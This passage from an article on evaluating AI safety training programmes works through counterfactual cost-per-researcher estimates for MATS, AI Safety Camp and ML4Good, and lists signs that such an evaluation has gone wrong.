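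People also disagree about who should do the evaluating. Kidd thinks Coefficient Giving's unpublished studies may be better than an independent one, because judging AI safety work takes rare technical knowledge. Researchers in the field disagree even about whether training models on human ratings of their answers has helped or harmed safety. Evaluators do need that knowledge to judge the value of research, but not to count how many rejected applicants found jobs. Kidd agreed that a capable independent evaluator would be best, and would fund one for the whole field if MATS didn't have a conflict of interest.

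Another commenter thought the programmes obviously work, so evaluating them at this stage would waste money. They preferred to hire a talented manager and reward them for improving a short-term performance figure. But a manager rewarded for the placement rate could raise it every year by admitting people who already had good prospects, while the programme changed fewer careers.

### The cost of one more researcher

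An estimate of the effect makes it possible to work out what the money bought:

cost per added researcher = cost per fellow ÷ (share of fellows who stay − share who would have stayed anyway).

Suppose a fellowship costs $40,000 per person, an invented figure, and 80% of fellows are in the field 18 months later. If 65% would have been there anyway, the programme adds 15 researchers per 100 fellows, at about $267,000 each. If only 40% would have been, it adds 40, at $100,000 each. A funder who knows only the budget and the placement rate can't tell which case applies.

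When the gain is small, a slight change in it greatly changes the cost per added researcher. At $40,000 per fellow, if 80% of fellows stay in the field and 75% would have stayed anyway, each added researcher costs $800,000. If a study found that 80% of 126 fellows and 65% of 63 near-miss applicants were in the field, the 95% interval for the gain would be about 1 to 29 percentage points. The cost per added researcher could then be anywhere from $140,000 to $3 million.

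The cost used should match the effect being measured. A regression discontinuity measures the effect on the marginal recipient, so the relevant cost is that of one extra place, including the stipend, housing and computing. To judge the whole programme, a funder needs the average effect and the full cost, including staff, offices and mentors' time, even when mentors don't charge for it.

In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)*, Holton and Yagudin put the cost of a camp for 100 people at $60,000 to $300,000, or $600 to $3,000 each. They followed 101 participants and found 21 who had published on AI or AI safety for the first time after the camp. Excluding those with earlier research experience left eight (7.9%) who had plausibly changed course because of the camp. They widened this to 5–10%, which gives $6,000 to $60,000 per added researcher, and regard $12,000 to $30,000 as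 the most likely range.

These costs are low, but they depend on a judgement about eight people. Holton and Yagudin had no comparison group, so some of the eight might have entered the field anyway. Only four survey respondents thought the camp had been pivotal. If none of the non-respondents changed course, the share is four in 249, or 1.6%, and the cost rises to between about $37,000 and $187,000. The report discloses that both of Arb's directors had attended a camp.

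MATS has published some of its costs. Its stipend and computing budget come to about $30,000 per fellow over ten weeks for autumn 2026 and up to $62,000 over 12 weeks for winter 2027, though some fellows won't use their full computing budget. These figures exclude housing, meals and travel, as well as the coaching, seminars and office space described in Manifund's *MATS Funding*. A forum commenter's older guess was $50,000 per person in total. At that price, an added researcher would cost $333,000 if 65% of fellows would have stayed in the field anyway, or $125,000 if 40% would have.

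This makes AI Safety Camp look several times cheaper, but the two programmes reach people at different stages. One participant entered the field through the camp, went on to MATS and then lived on research grants. The cost of adding that researcher includes all three, so crediting the camp alone understates it. Holton and Yagudin also compared the camp with the roughly $80,000 a year it costs to fund an existing AI safety researcher. A reply to the assessment called that a false equivalence, because a field can't fund researchers nobody has trained.

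A very cheap programme can match a fellowship's cost per added researcher with an effect too small to detect in a trial of realistic size. ML4Good has put the cost of a bootcamp at about €30,000 for around 20 people, or €1,500 each. To match a $50,000 fellowship that adds 15 researchers per 100 fellows, a bootcamp needs to raise the share of participants who enter the field by only about half a percentage point. A trial would need about 100,000 people in each group to detect a rise from 20% to 20.5%, and ML4Good teaches about 240 a year. Such a programme can test only earlier steps, such as whether its participants apply for more fellowships than similar people who weren't admitted.

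### Displacement and acceleration

Displacement raises the cost per added researcher. To account for it, the evaluator divides the earlier figure by the share of jobs that would not otherwise have gone to someone equally good. If that share is half, $267,000 becomes $533,000 and $100,000 becomes $200,000.

To find the share, the evaluator has to ask employers, which the auditor thinks could take a single question. When an organisation hires a fellow, the evaluator asks who else was on the final list and what the organisation would have done without this candidate. Records of how long vacancies stay open and how often employers readvertise them would show which jobs are hard to fill. The careers charity 80,000 Hours has come closest to this. It counted 15 of its headhunting placements in which the employer hired someone it hadn't otherwise been considering.

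Acceleration lowers the cost if the evaluator counts researcher-years, as in the previous section, instead of people. Suppose a programme funds 100 fellows at $40,000 each. Of these, 65 would have joined the field anyway but start six months sooner, and 15 join only because of the fellowship and stay for five years. The new people add 75 years and the earlier starts add 32.5, so each researcher-year costs about $37,000, compared with $53,000 if earlier starts are ignored. If 40 of the 80 who join would have done so anyway, and the other 40 are new, acceleration only cuts the cost from $20,000 to about $18,000, because most of the benefit comes from new people. Acceleration therefore matters most for programmes that add the fewest researchers and for funders who expect only the next two years to count. On a two-year horizon, the cost in the first case falls from $133,000 to $64,000.

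The assumptions about later years can matter as much as the data. In the discussion of the Arb assessment, its lead author, Sam Holton, started from ten years of work per researcher at $30,000 each, or 333 years of research per $1 million. Discounting each future year by 20% reduced this to 150. Assuming that only half of the new people would become research scientists, and counting nothing for the engineers, reduced it to about 75. A three-year delay before they started would have halved it again. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* presents similar models and cautions that they should support decisions, not determine them.

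### Signs that an evaluation has gone wrong

The easiest mistake to spot is dividing the cost by all the alumni still in the field, instead of only those who stayed because of the programme. At $40,000 per fellow and 80% retention, a programme may report a cost of $50,000 per researcher, which is less than a fifth of the $267,000 in the earlier example. A report that gives one cost with no range, or doesn't state what share would have stayed anyway, probably contains this mistake.

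Another bad sign is a difference between the groups before the decision. If 40% of fellows and 20% of near-miss applicants had already published on AI safety when they applied, that difference explains part of the gap afterwards. A good report includes such comparisons, along with the number of applicants who scored just above and just below the cutoff, since an unusually large number just above it suggests that somebody raised the scores of favoured applicants.

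It helps to compare the final report with the registered plan. An evaluator may have good reasons to change an outcome measure, and should explain them. If the plan names full-time work at 18 months but the report leads with "engagement with the field" at six months, the most likely reason for the change is that the original result was disappointing.

A finding of "no effect" deserves as much suspicion as a very positive one, because the study may have been too small to detect an effect. Evaluators can check for this if they decide beforehand what gain would justify the cost. If a programme needs to add ten researchers per 100 fellows to be worth funding, an interval from −5 to +25 leaves open whether it does, while an interval from −3 to +4 indicates that it falls short.

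Funders can also add up the number of added researchers that programmes claim for a given year. If the total exceeds the number of people who entered the field that year, the claims overlap or are too high. Registered evaluations that never appear are harder to notice, so a funder should keep a list of their due dates and ask for the data when an evaluation is late.
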